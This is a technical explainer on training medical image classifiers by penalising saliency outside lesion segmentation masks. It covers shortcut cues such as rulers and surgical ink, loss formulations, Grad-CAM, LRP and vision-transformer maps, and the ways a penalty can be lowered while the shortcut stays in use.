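# Training medical image classifiers with segmentation masks on their saliency maps: loss functions, tests and failures

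## What a mask penalty is meant to correct

A medical image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph or scan and returns a diagnosis. It can score well in testing while relying on something other than the disease, such as a ruler in the frame or the mark of a particular scanner. Mask penalties are one proposed remedy. During training, developers compute a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region by its importance to the network's output, and compare it with an outline of the lesion. Importance outside the outline adds to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The approach is a form of explanation-guided learning. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty changes how the network reaches a diagnosis or mainly changes the map.

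### The ruler beside the mole

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) measured how scale bars affect Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added six designs of scale bar to dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin without surface glare) of 130 moles, of which 107 were benign and 23 were melanomas. Without a bar, the classifier correctly identified 94 of the 107 benign moles (87.9%) as benign. Four of the six designs lowered that share to between 43.9% and zero, so with the worst design it classified every benign mole as a melanoma. The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly. The moles were the same in all seven sets of images, so the bars caused the additional false alarms.

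Roberto Novoa, one of the Stanford researchers behind a widely publicised 2017 skin cancer classifier, said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that his own system had the same fault because training images with rulers were, on average, more likely to show a malignant lesion. The association persists in public data. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and the melanoma class in the 2019 collection of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which holds 25,331 dermoscopic images. The correlation is modest, but *CAMEO* (2026) lists embedded rulers among the recurring cues in dermoscopy datasets that classifiers learn instead of the lesion.

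A feature of this kind is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Shortcuts can also make a classifier miss cancers. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network on ISIC images in which coloured calibration patches lie beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, outside the lesion. The share that the network recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% (about 320 images) to 19.1% (about 69).

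Newer kinds of model have the same problem. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests the effect of the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Painting such marks onto synthetic pictures of plain skin shifted the models towards a malignant answer, although for lighter skin the effect faded once the prompt included worked examples.

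### Logits, losses and maps

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit z is enough. The probability of melanoma is then 1/(1 + e^−z), so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means 88%. The training loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the average loss over the training images.

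An invented classifier with only two inputs shows why this procedure picks up rulers. Let the lesion input be +1 when the lesion looks malignant and −1 when it looks benign, let the ruler input be 1 when a ruler is present and 0 otherwise, and let

z = 2 × lesion + 3 × ruler.

For a melanoma photographed with a ruler, z is 5, the probability of melanoma is 99.3% and the loss is 0.007. If the ruler's weight were zero, z would be 2, the probability 88.1% and the loss 0.127. Both versions get the diagnosis right, but the version that uses the ruler has the lower loss, so training moves towards it as long as rulers mostly accompany melanomas. For a benign mole photographed next to a ruler, however, the ruler raises z from −2 to 1 and the probability of melanoma from 12% to 73%.

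A saliency map of this classifier could show its two weights, 2 on the lesion and 3 on the ruler, as attribution scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as the narrow task of splitting one prediction into contributions from its input features, and separates it from the causal question of how the prediction would change if someone altered a feature. The two coincide in this toy linear model but often differ in a deep network, and that difference causes much of the trouble with mask penalties.

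The last component is the segmentation mask, a binary image with 1 on every pixel of the lesion (or organ) and 0 everywhere else. Dermatology has public masks because the ISIC challenges made outlining the lesion a separate task alongside classification, as *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (2017) describes. In the toy example, the mask covers the lesion but not the ruler, so 2/5 of the saliency lies inside it and 3/5 outside.

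### The training objective

Nearly every method of this type minimises a sum of the form

total loss = classification loss + λ × saliency term.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, both add a saliency term to the classification loss, with a penalty weight λ that sets how much it counts relative to that loss. The classification loss compares the network's output with the correct label, so it contains no information about where in the image the output came from. The saliency term compares the saliency map with a target that a person has supplied, and contains no information about whether the diagnosis is right. Rieger and colleagues set the target importance to zero for the coloured patches in the ISIC images. With a lesion mask, the target is usually zero everywhere outside the lesion.

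The toy classifier shows what that exchange rate does. Let the saliency term be the share of saliency outside the mask, and compare the two versions on the melanoma with the ruler:

| | Classification loss | Share outside mask | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the ruler | 0.007 | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.307 |
| Ignores the ruler | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

At λ = 0.1, using the ruler still reduces the classification loss by more than it adds in penalty. Above about λ = 0.2, the added penalty is larger than the reduction. A real network has millions of weights and many ways to lower either term, but a penalty that is too weak still leaves the shortcut in place.

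If the penalty's weight, λ, is too large, the penalty overwhelms the classification loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found that their network then did no better than random guessing. Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation images. Ross and colleagues warn against relying on this method here, because validation images from the same source contain the same rulers and so favour a λ that lets the network keep using the rulers as a shortcut. They suggest raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are roughly equal.

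A penalty can redirect a network only if the data contain another cue that predicts the class. Ross and colleagues built a set of tiny colour images in which two rules separated the classes equally well, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training found the corner rule every time. When they penalised saliency in the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule, and when they penalised both regions, its accuracy fell to chance. Melanoma images are a harder case because the lesion itself may be ambiguous and the ruler may be the easier cue in the training set.

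All of this depends on faithful explanations, as the early papers openly state. Ross and colleagues argue that constraining explanations should change a model's behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour accurately, and Rieger and colleagues likewise assume a "truthful explanation method". This is a strong assumption, given that Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that every attribution method makes assumptions and defines importance through choices its users rarely see.

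### Four properties that can improve separately

Papers on mask penalties tend to promise a "better" model, but "better" can mean at least four things. Dembinsky and colleagues measure these separately, and the distinctions matter for interpreting any result in this field.

Robustness here means accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer holds, for instance where rulers lie beside benign moles as often as beside melanomas. An ordinary test set cannot measure it, because the shortcut works there too. The network of Nauta and colleagues correctly classified 75.0% of benign lesions on the full test set, but only 53.7% once they left out the images with patches. The shortcut does not explain the whole gap. When they painted over the patches with synthetic skin, the network still correctly classified 78.8% of the benign lesions in those images, so these lesions were probably easier to begin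 with. The full test set still overstates how well the network performs without the shortcut, and a network that does not use the shortcut may well score worse on it.

Reliance is how much the prediction depends on a given part of the image, and it is measured by changing that part. Painting over the patches measures reliance without using a saliency map. It moved the prediction towards malignant for 99.7% of the patched benign images, by 0.268 in probability on average. A network that finds a second shortcut can rely less on a known one without relying more on the lesion.

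Localisation is the spatial agreement between the saliency map and the mask. It usually stands in for plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a human expects. Both compare the map with an expectation without checking how the network behaves.

Faithfulness (also called fidelity) is how well the map identifies what drives the output, whether or not that is medically sensible. For example, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a commercial classifier on images of 130 lesions with and without violet surgical ink. With the ink, the share of benign moles correctly classified as benign fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and heat maps made from the network's gradients highlighted the ink. A dermatologist would reject such a map as an account of melanoma, but it appears to describe the classifier correctly, which is what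 an auditor needs. Dembinsky and colleagues observed the same problem in their own test images, where maps of a network that relied on a shortcut could score as highly faithful because they picked out the shortcut.

Suppose, then, that a developer starts with a classifier that reads the ruler and trains it with a lesion mask. Several outcomes are possible:

| What the classifier uses | Where the map points | Accuracy when rulers are uninformative | Reliance on the lesion | Localisation | Faithfulness |
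|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler (no change) | Ruler | Poor | Low | Poor | Good |
| Ruler | Lesion | Poor | Low | Good | Poor |
| Skin tone around the lesion | Surrounding skin | Possibly better | Low | Poor | Good |
| Lesion | Lesion and ruler | Good | High | Middling | Poor |
| Lesion | Lesion | Good | High | Good | Good |

The second outcome is the most worrying. The map moves onto the lesion and localisation improves, but the classifier still raises a false alarm whenever a ruler appears. This is arguably worse than no change, because the original map at least revealed the fault. The third outcome, in which the classifier swaps one shortcut for another, is less obvious but quite possible. *CAMEO* names background skin tone as another recurring shortcut in dermoscopy data, and a classifier that switched from rulers to skin tone would pass a test with rearranged rulers but fail on patients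 with a different complexion. Faithfulness can also rise without any change in the classifier if an accurate map replaces a poor map of a network that relies on rulers.

The ink study also shows that a classifier's behaviour can improve without the use of explanations. With each image cropped to the lesion, the classifier correctly classified 97.2% of the benign moles, compared with 84.1% on uncropped images without ink. This suggests that the surroundings did some harm even without ink, although cropping also changes the scale at which the network receives the lesion.

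### Where the method came from

Ross and colleagues introduced the mask penalty in 2017 using input gradients, which are saliency maps made of the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. An annotator marks pixels that should not matter, and the loss grows with the size of the gradient at those pixels. Drucker and Le Cun had already penalised input gradients across the whole input in 1992 to improve generalisation, and Zaidan and colleagues had used passages highlighted by annotators to train text classifiers in 2007. To test the penalty on images, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. Penalising gradients on the squares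 raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same level the network reached on ordinary digits.

*GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty using lesion segmentations. It was aimed at data pooled from several hospitals, where visible equipment or differences in acquisition settings can identify the institution and, through it, the likely diagnosis. Ross and colleagues marked a nuisance they had planted themselves, whereas an annotator drawing a lesion mask needs to know only where the lesion is. The penalty then applies to everything outside the outline, including artefacts that nobody has noticed yet and any real signs of disease.

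## Choosing the saliency map to train on

A mask penalty is computed from the saliency map, so training can lower it only by changing quantities that enter the map's formula. The penalty does not correct parts of the network that the formula leaves out, however much they influence the diagnosis. Saliency maps also differ in how finely they divide the image and in how much computation they require at every training step.

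### Input gradients

The input gradients that Ross and colleagues penalised have the simplest formula. The score of pixel i is

g_i = ∂z/∂x_i,

the change in the logit z per unit change in the pixel value x_i. Every pixel has its own score, so the mask needs no resizing. A typical penalty adds up the squares of g_i over all pixels outside the mask. Once that sum is close to zero, small changes to the background no longer move the logit.

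Large changes to pixels outside the mask can still alter the output when the gradient there is zero. Suppose a ruler adds 3 × min(r, 1) to the logit, where r measures how prominent the ruler is. At r = 1.5 the ruler adds 3, but the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero. Sarpong and Commey call this gradient saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value does not help, because the product is still zero. It also makes the penalty ignore the gradient at pixels whose value is zero, which after the usual image normalisation are pixels of average brightness.

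### The derivative of a derivative

To update the network, training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. A gradient-based saliency term already contains a derivative, so training has to differentiate a second time. A network with one hidden unit is enough to show this. Let

z = v × ReLU(w × x + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. While the unit is active, ∂z/∂x is w × v. With w = 2 and v = 1.5, the gradient is 3 and the squared penalty is 9. The derivative of that penalty is 2wv² = 9 with respect to w and 2w²v = 12 with respect to v, so a training step shrinks both weights. The bias b does not appear in w × v, and the penalty leaves it alone.

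*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) proves this for ReLU networks of any depth when the penalty applies to the gradients of logits. A unit's bias helps set the threshold at which it responds, so the penalty can weaken a unit that detects rulers but cannot directly raise that threshold.

Etmann treats training with a penalty on the saliency map as ordinary training of a network twice as deep, which runs the original forward pass and then the backward pass that produces the map. With L layers, a normal training step takes 2L − 1 of the most compute-intensive layer operations. A penalty on input gradients raises this to 5L − 2 in general, or to 4L − 1 for a ReLU network with a penalty on a logit's gradient. For 50 layers, the counts are 99, 248 and 199, so the penalty makes each step take about two to two and a half times as many of these operations.

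Memory use rises for the same reason. Backpropagation stores each layer's activations until it has computed that layer's gradients (*Training DNNs in O(1) memory with MEM-DFA using Random Matrices*, 2020), and the longer network adds the intermediate results of the first backward pass. *Chainer* (2019), a paper on a deep learning framework, warns that a naive implementation also creates circular references that keep memory in use unnecessarily. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained on chest X-rays in batches of only 12, partly because of the memory their saliency maps required.

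The running time also depends on how the code computes the maps. Computing them one at a time takes a backward pass for each image in the batch. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead sums the logits of all the images and runs a single backward pass on the sum. This gives the same gradients as separate passes if each logit depends only on its own image. Batch normalisation breaks this condition because it rescales each image's features using statistics from the whole batch. The single pass is therefore exact for a map taken after the last batch normalisation layer, but not for the input gradients of a network that contains such layers.

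With this method, the training overhead ranged from 0.2% to 72.6% across six networks and three datasets. Hundal and colleagues attribute the differences to model size, but size cannot fully explain them. EfficientNet-B0 had the highest overhead, although it has fewer than half as many weights as ResNet-18, whose overhead never exceeded 5%.

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network produces feature maps, also called channels, which are grids recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build a saliency map from the channels of the last convolutional layer. If A^k_ij is the value of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid, the weight of the channel is its average gradient:

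α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂z/∂A^k_ij.

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k × A^k_ij).

For example, a 2 × 2 grid might have the lesion in the top-left cell and a ruler in the bottom-right. Channel 1 responds to lesion texture and channel 2 to rulers.

| Cell | Channel 1: value | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: value | Channel 2: gradient | Grad-CAM |
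|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (lesion) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right (ruler) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The channel weights are the average gradients, 0.5 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2. The top-left cell of the map is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the bottom-right cell is 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The map sums to 5, and 40% of that total lies inside the lesion mask.

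Grad-CAM's averaging reduces the ruler's gradient of 4 to a channel weight of 1, because the other three cells are empty. HiResCAM, which Sarpong and Commey present as a correction to Grad-CAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient. It would give the ruler 8 out of a total of 13, or 62% of the saliency, compared with 40% under Grad-CAM. A penalty on the Grad-CAM map would therefore underestimate the ruler's influence.

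The two methods agree when the network ends by averaging each channel over all positions and passing the averages through one linear layer, because every cell in a channel then has the same gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM in such a network reduces to an older method, CAM, which uses the linear layer's weights as its channel weights. A developer can then compute the map during the forward pass, without second derivatives.

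The ReLU at the end of the formula hides evidence against the class. For example, the coloured patches in the images of Nauta and colleagues count against melanoma. If channel 2 detected such a patch with a weight of −1, the bottom-right cell would be −2, which the ReLU would set to zero. The share inside the mask would rise to 67%, and the penalty would not push the classifier to ignore the patch. A map for the benign class would show the patch.

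### Stopping gradients at the channel weights

Developers can avoid the second derivative by treating the channel weights α_k as fixed numbers when they differentiate the penalty. The code still needs a backward pass to compute the weights, but it does not have to keep that pass in memory or differentiate through it.

This changes which parts of the network the penalty affects. In the example, the saliency outside the mask is 2α_1 + 2α_2 = 3. Training can reduce the ruler's part by lowering the ruler feature, where the derivative is α_2 = 1, or by lowering α_2 itself, where the derivative is 2. If the α weights are held fixed, the penalty can only change the feature maps, so it trains the earlier layers to stop detecting the ruler but doesn't train the later layers to stop using it. As the feature shrinks, the classification loss may increase the later layers' weight on it to compensate.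 But α_2 is recomputed at the next step, so a larger weight also makes the penalty push harder against the feature.

Differentiating through the weights can let a network whose later layers treat each position separately remove the ruler from the map without reducing its contribution to the logit. Suppose training changes the gradients of channel 2 in the three empty cells from 0 to −4/3. The channel's average gradient is now zero, so the ruler disappears from the map. But the channel's value in the empty cells is zero, so the ruler contributes exactly as much to the logit as before. A penalty that treats the weights as fixed does not push the network towards this solution.

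### Lesions smaller than a grid cell

Selvaraju and colleagues obtained saliency maps of 14 × 14 cells for the VGG and AlexNet networks. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell covers 256 pixels (16 × 16), so a 10 × 10 pixel lesion in the middle of a cell fills 39% of it. If the developer shrinks the mask to the grid and keeps only cells that are at least half lesion, the mask is empty and the penalty pushes saliency off the lesion. Keeping every cell that the lesion touches avoids this, but the penalty then also ignores the other 156 pixels in the cell, which is enough room for a ruler mark.

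Enlarging the map to the size of the image does not recover the lost detail. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, spreads one active cell over an area of about 32 × 32 pixels, and only 28% of the map's total falls on the lesion. A network that used only the lesion would still be penalised for the other 72%. A cell in a deep layer can also carry information from well outside its own square.

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from these layers distinguish much less clearly between classes. Hundal and colleagues trained Grad-CAM maps on masks and measured the overlap between the two as intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area). The overlap reached 67% to 81% on photographs of pets and flowers but only 34% to 44% on breast ultrasound, possibly in part because lesions are small.

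### Which score to differentiate

All these gradients need a number to differentiate, and a classifier offers several. Many networks with two classes output two logits, m for melanoma and b for benign, and the probability of melanoma depends only on the difference m − b. Suppose a network starts with

m = 2 × lesion + 3 × ruler, b = 0,

and training changes it to

m = 2 × lesion, b = −3 × ruler.

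The difference m − b is unchanged, so every prediction is too, but the ruler no longer appears in the map of the melanoma logit. It still appears in the map of the benign logit, but with negative values, which Grad-CAM's ReLU sets to zero. A Grad-CAM penalty on the logit of the correct class, the score that Hundal and colleagues use, would therefore miss the ruler on both melanomas and benign moles. Differentiating m − b avoids this problem. In a network with only one logit, z already serves as that difference.

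The probability p also depends on both logits, but its gradient is the gradient of m − b multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.105 at 88% and 0.0066 at 99.3%. A probability near 0 or 1 is saturated, so even a sizeable change in the logits barely changes it. If the penalty squares the gradient, the penalty on p at 99.3% is about 0.00004 times the penalty on m − b. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without relying any less on the ruler.

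Selvaraju and colleagues avoid the problem by using the score before it is converted to a probability. Faruqui and Dubey found that logit differences concentrated saliency in the annotated region better than probabilities did, and they suggest saturation as the reason. However, they also rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, which should cancel a factor that multiplies every cell equally.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

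Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the value of the logit among the units of the network, working backwards one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. In its basic rule, the relevance of unit i is

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / Σ_i′ a_i′ w_i′j] × R_j,

where a_i is the unit's activation and w_ij is the weight that connects it to unit j in the next layer. Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the toy classifier from earlier, a melanoma with a ruler has a logit of 5, of which LRP assigns 2 to the lesion and 3 to the ruler. The relevances add up to the logit, so a penalty on the background acts on a definite portion of the score, at the resolution of single pixels.

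The division is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, the rule assigns them relevances of 30 and −29. A common variant adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the relevances shrink to 15 and −14.5, but they add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

Sarpong and Commey note that, for ReLU networks without biases, this variant of LRP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so it also assigns no relevance to pixels with a value of zero. They add that some LRP rules assign relevance to inputs that have no effect on the output. A penalty on such a map could penalize the classifier for pixels that don't affect its output. Training must also differentiate through the whole relevance pass. The chest X-ray classifier ISNet was trained this way despite the extra computation.

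### Maps for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. In every block of the network, an attention layer updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and in the standard design the classifier uses only this token.

Hundal and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to transformers by arranging the patch tokens in a grid, which has 14 × 14 cells for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches. Attention rollout instead multiplies the matrices (A^(l) + I)/2 across all blocks l, where A^(l) is the attention matrix of block l and the identity matrix I represents the information each token keeps from the previous block. Rollout needs no gradients, but it gives the same map for every class. Sarpong and Commey caution that different attention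 patterns can produce almost identical predictions, so moving the attention onto a lesion may not change the diagnosis.

Ben Itzhak, Kiryati and colleagues, in *Localization-Guided Supervision for Robust Medical Image Classification by Vision Transformers*, designed a map specifically for training. Their method, LGM-ViT, combines two maps from the last block:

M = β × M_attention + (1 − β) × M_embedding.

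M_attention is the attention that the class token pays to each patch, averaged over the block's 12 parallel attention heads. M_embedding is the average of the 768 numbers in each patch token after the block. Both start as 16 × 16 grids, which the method enlarges to the 256 × 256 image. The loss is

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × KL(softmax(M), smoothed mask).

The softmax converts the map to positive values that sum to 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the result is from a blurred copy of the mask. For images without the target, such as slices with no tumour, the method sets the second term to zero. After a search, Ben Itzhak and colleagues set λ to 1,000 for one dataset and 250 for the other. These values can't be compared with λ in other methods, because the scale of the term depends on how it averages over pixels.

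The tests of LGM-ViT used individual slices of medical scans. One task was to detect tumour tissue in brain MRI from BraTS2020, which has 369 cases from 19 institutions. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.8%, and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 89.5% to 91.4%. Performance on this task levelled off once about a third of the training scans had masks. The other task was to detect whether the liver was visible in abdominal CT from LiTS17, which has 131 cases from seven sites. The gains were much larger, with accuracy rising from 84.7% to 92.2% and F1 from 79.1% to 88.8%, but this is a weaker test of medical value because it involves detecting an organ rather than a disease.

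These are averages over three training runs, measured on held-out data from the same collections. Ben Itzhak and colleagues present the method as a way to improve robustness, but they did not test it on scans from new hospitals or on images with an altered background. Their example maps, which fit the tumours closely, come from training images.

They also repeated the liver experiment with other maps in the same loss. GAE, one of the alternatives, combines attention weights with their gradients:

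| Map used in training | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 84.7 |
| Attention in the last block | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| GAE | 84.3 | 88.6 |
| Attention rollout | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| Patch embeddings | 87.5 | 91.3 |
| Attention and embeddings combined | 88.8 | 92.2 |

The softmax may put the attention map at a disadvantage. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so after the softmax the highest pixel can be at most 2.7 times the lowest, and the map is far too flat to match a compact mask. Embedding values are not limited to that range, so their map can have sharper peaks.

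The success of the patch embeddings is harder to reconcile with the idea that the penalty corrects what the diagnosis depends on. The classifier uses only the class token after the last block, so the patch tokens that make up M_embedding do not affect the prediction. The penalty can influence the diagnosis only indirectly, through weights that the patch tokens share with the class token and through earlier blocks. It may therefore work much like a second task, in which the network learns better features by learning to outline the liver. Comparing the method with a network that predicts the mask as a separate output could test this explanation, but Ben Itzhak and colleagues did not make that comparison.

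## Penalising attribution outside the mask

The loss has to reduce the saliency map and the mask to a single number. Most methods use one of four measures: the size of the attribution outside the mask, its share of the total attribution, separate averages for the inside and the outside, or the pixel-by-pixel difference between map and mask. Faruqui and Dubey point out that papers typically use one formula without trying the others. The choice matters because a change to the network that lowers one measure can leave another unchanged or raise it.

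### The size of the gradient outside the mask

Ross and colleagues could have asked for large gradients on the relevant pixels or for small gradients on the irrelevant ones. They chose the latter. In many models even the relevant gradients should be small when an image lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be. Their penalty is

Σ_i [A_i × ∂(log p_1 + … + log p_K)/∂x_i]²,

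where A_i is 1 on pixels that should not matter and 0 elsewhere, and p_1 to p_K are the probabilities of the K classes. With a lesion mask M, A is simply 1 − M.

Ross and colleagues report that differentiating log probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing them over the classes gave slightly more stable results than taking only the predicted class, perhaps because the latter causes jumps near the decision boundary. The two-class case suggests a further reason to use the sum. If p is the probability of melanoma and z is the logit, the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂x_i. The penalty squares this derivative, so at p = 99.3% it is still 97% of what the logit itself would give. The log probability of the predicted class alone would have the factor 1 − p, which leads to the saturation described earlier. But the factor for the sum is zero at p = 50%, so an image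 on which the network is undecided adds nothing to the penalty, no matter how steeply the logit depends on the ruler.

The GradMask penalty of Simpson and colleagues is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the gradient outside the lesion of y_1, the network's output for the unhealthy class. Halving every gradient halves this penalty, whereas it would quarter a squared norm. A "contrast" variant uses the gradient of |y_1 − y_0|, where y_0 is the output for the healthy class. Simpson and colleagues argue that an input change that moves both outputs together is not overfitting, because it does not help to tell the classes apart. If the outputs are logits, the variant also penalises the ruler's influence when the network moves it from one logit to the other.

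They compared only the contrast variant with training without a penalty, using four small sets of medical scans and 20 random seeds for each. The abstract gives a gain of 1–3% in test accuracy and the results section gives 1–4%, but the table reports AUC instead, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

| Task | Training images | AUC without penalty | AUC with penalty |
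|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 128 | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| Pancreas tumour | 128 | 0.776 | 0.783 |
| Brain tumour | 128 | 0.826 | 0.798 |
| Heart | 64 | 0.864 | 0.877 |

The AUC for brain tumours falls, and this is the clearest of the four differences relative to the spread over the 20 seeds. The paper may have the two brain-tumour figures in the wrong order. Swapping them would give relative gains of 0.9% to 3.5% across the four tasks, which fits the 1–4% reported in the paper's text. Even then, the results would concern overfitting in very small training sets. Simpson and colleagues did not test whether the penalty stopped the classifiers from using hospital-specific features.

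The penalty may help when there is little training data. On the tiny colour images described earlier, Ross and colleagues needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy when they penalised every pixel except the four corners, and almost 10,000 without the penalty. But those corners fully determined the class. When they penalised the corners instead, leaving the network to find the harder rule, accuracy with few examples was lower than with no penalty.

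### The share of attribution outside the mask

Let I be the total attribution inside the mask and O the total outside. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines relevance mass accuracy (RMA) as I/(I + O). The corresponding loss is the share outside the mask:

1 − RMA = O/(I + O).

The toy classifier in the introduction used this loss. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) describe a nearly identical one, the Energy loss, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. They count only positive attributions and minimise −RMA, which differs from 1 − RMA by a constant and so trains the network identically.

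RMA began as a way to grade explanation methods. If the right evidence lies inside a known region and the network uses it, a low score means the saliency map is wrong. Using RMA as a loss instead means assuming that the map is right and training the network to raise the score.

The derivative of the outside share is I/(I + O)² with respect to outside attribution O, and −O/(I + O)² with respect to inside attribution I. For the toy classifier, with 2 on the lesion and 3 on the ruler, these are 0.08 and −0.12. A small increase in the lesion's attribution therefore lowers the loss more than an equal decrease in the ruler's, and the imbalance grows with the ruler's dominance. So the loss mainly favours raising the lesion's attribution in the cases where a developer would most like to remove the ruler's.

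Rao and colleagues tested whether the share loss changes behaviour on Waterbirds-100, a synthetic set of bird photographs. In the training images every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, but in the test images the background does not predict the type of bird. With bounding boxes for 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, averaged over four runs, and overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2%. The guided network still misclassified 44% of the waterbirds on land, so the background still had much of its influence.

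They also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background and treating the bird as the shortcut. Accuracy on the same difficult group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. The penalty can therefore move a network towards either cue, which is hard to explain as general regularisation. These results come from B-cos networks, whose design makes each pixel's attribution equal to its contribution to the output. They support the argument that constraining a faithful explanation changes the model, but are weaker evidence about Grad-CAM on an ordinary network.

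### Two ways to lower the loss and keep the ruler

Suppose the attribution is 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 outside it, all of the latter on a ruler. The squared penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, and the share of attribution outside the mask is 0.2/0.6 = 33%.

If training halves both attributions, the squared penalty falls to 0.1² = 0.01, but the outside share is still 33%. Halving every weight in a linear classifier without a bias has this effect. It also halves the logits without changing their signs, so with a cut-off of 50% every diagnosis stays the same, including the false alarms next to rulers. The classification loss does little to prevent this. For the toy melanoma with a ruler, halving the logit from 5 to 2.5 raises the cross-entropy from 0.007 to 0.079 but lowers the squared penalty on the ruler from 9 to 2.25.

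Alternatively, training can raise the attribution inside the mask to 1.2 and leave the attribution on the ruler at 0.2. The outside share then falls to 0.2/1.4 = 14%, but the squared penalty stays at 0.2² = 0.04.

This second change is not always an evasion. If the extra attribution comes from the network responding three times as strongly to the lesion, the ruler still adds as much to the logit as before but changes the diagnosis less often. Suppose the logit is 0.4 × lesion + 0.2 × ruler, and the lesion input runs from −1 (clearly benign) to +1 (clearly malignant). A ruler then turns a benign diagnosis into a malignant one for any lesion between −0.5 and 0. With a lesion weight of 1.2, it does so only between about −0.17 and 0. Halving both weights does not change the range.

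But a network can also raise the inside attribution without responding more to the lesion. If the map shows absolute input gradients and two neighbouring lesion pixels acquire additional gradients of +0.4 and −0.4, the inside total rises by 0.8 to 1.2. Their effects on the logit cancel when the two pixels are equally bright, as neighbouring pixels usually are, at least approximately. The outside share falls to 14%, but the classifier makes almost the same predictions. Counting only positive attributions does not prevent this, since gradients of +0.8 and −0.8 would also add 0.8 to the inside total.

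Many implementations rescale the map before they compute the loss, which changes which of the two routes lowers it. In their comparison, Rao and colleagues divide the map by its largest absolute value before applying the squared penalty of Ross and colleagues. Attributions of 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 outside then become 1 and 0.5, and the penalty is 0.25. With this rescaling, the squared penalty behaves like the share. Halving both attributions leaves it unchanged, because the rescaled map is the same, but raising the inside attribution to 1.2 cuts the rescaled outside attribution to 0.17 and the penalty to 0.03.

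### Separate terms for the inside and the outside

Zhuang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attention to Regions of Lesion for Imbalanced Medical Image Recognition*, use a mask penalty to help a network learn rare diseases from few images. Their method, CARE, scores the two regions separately. Let F be a Grad-CAM map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two terms are

L_in = −min(mean of F inside the box, τ)

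L_out = mean of F outside the box,

and the full objective is

(1 − α) × classification loss + α × (L_in + w × L_out).

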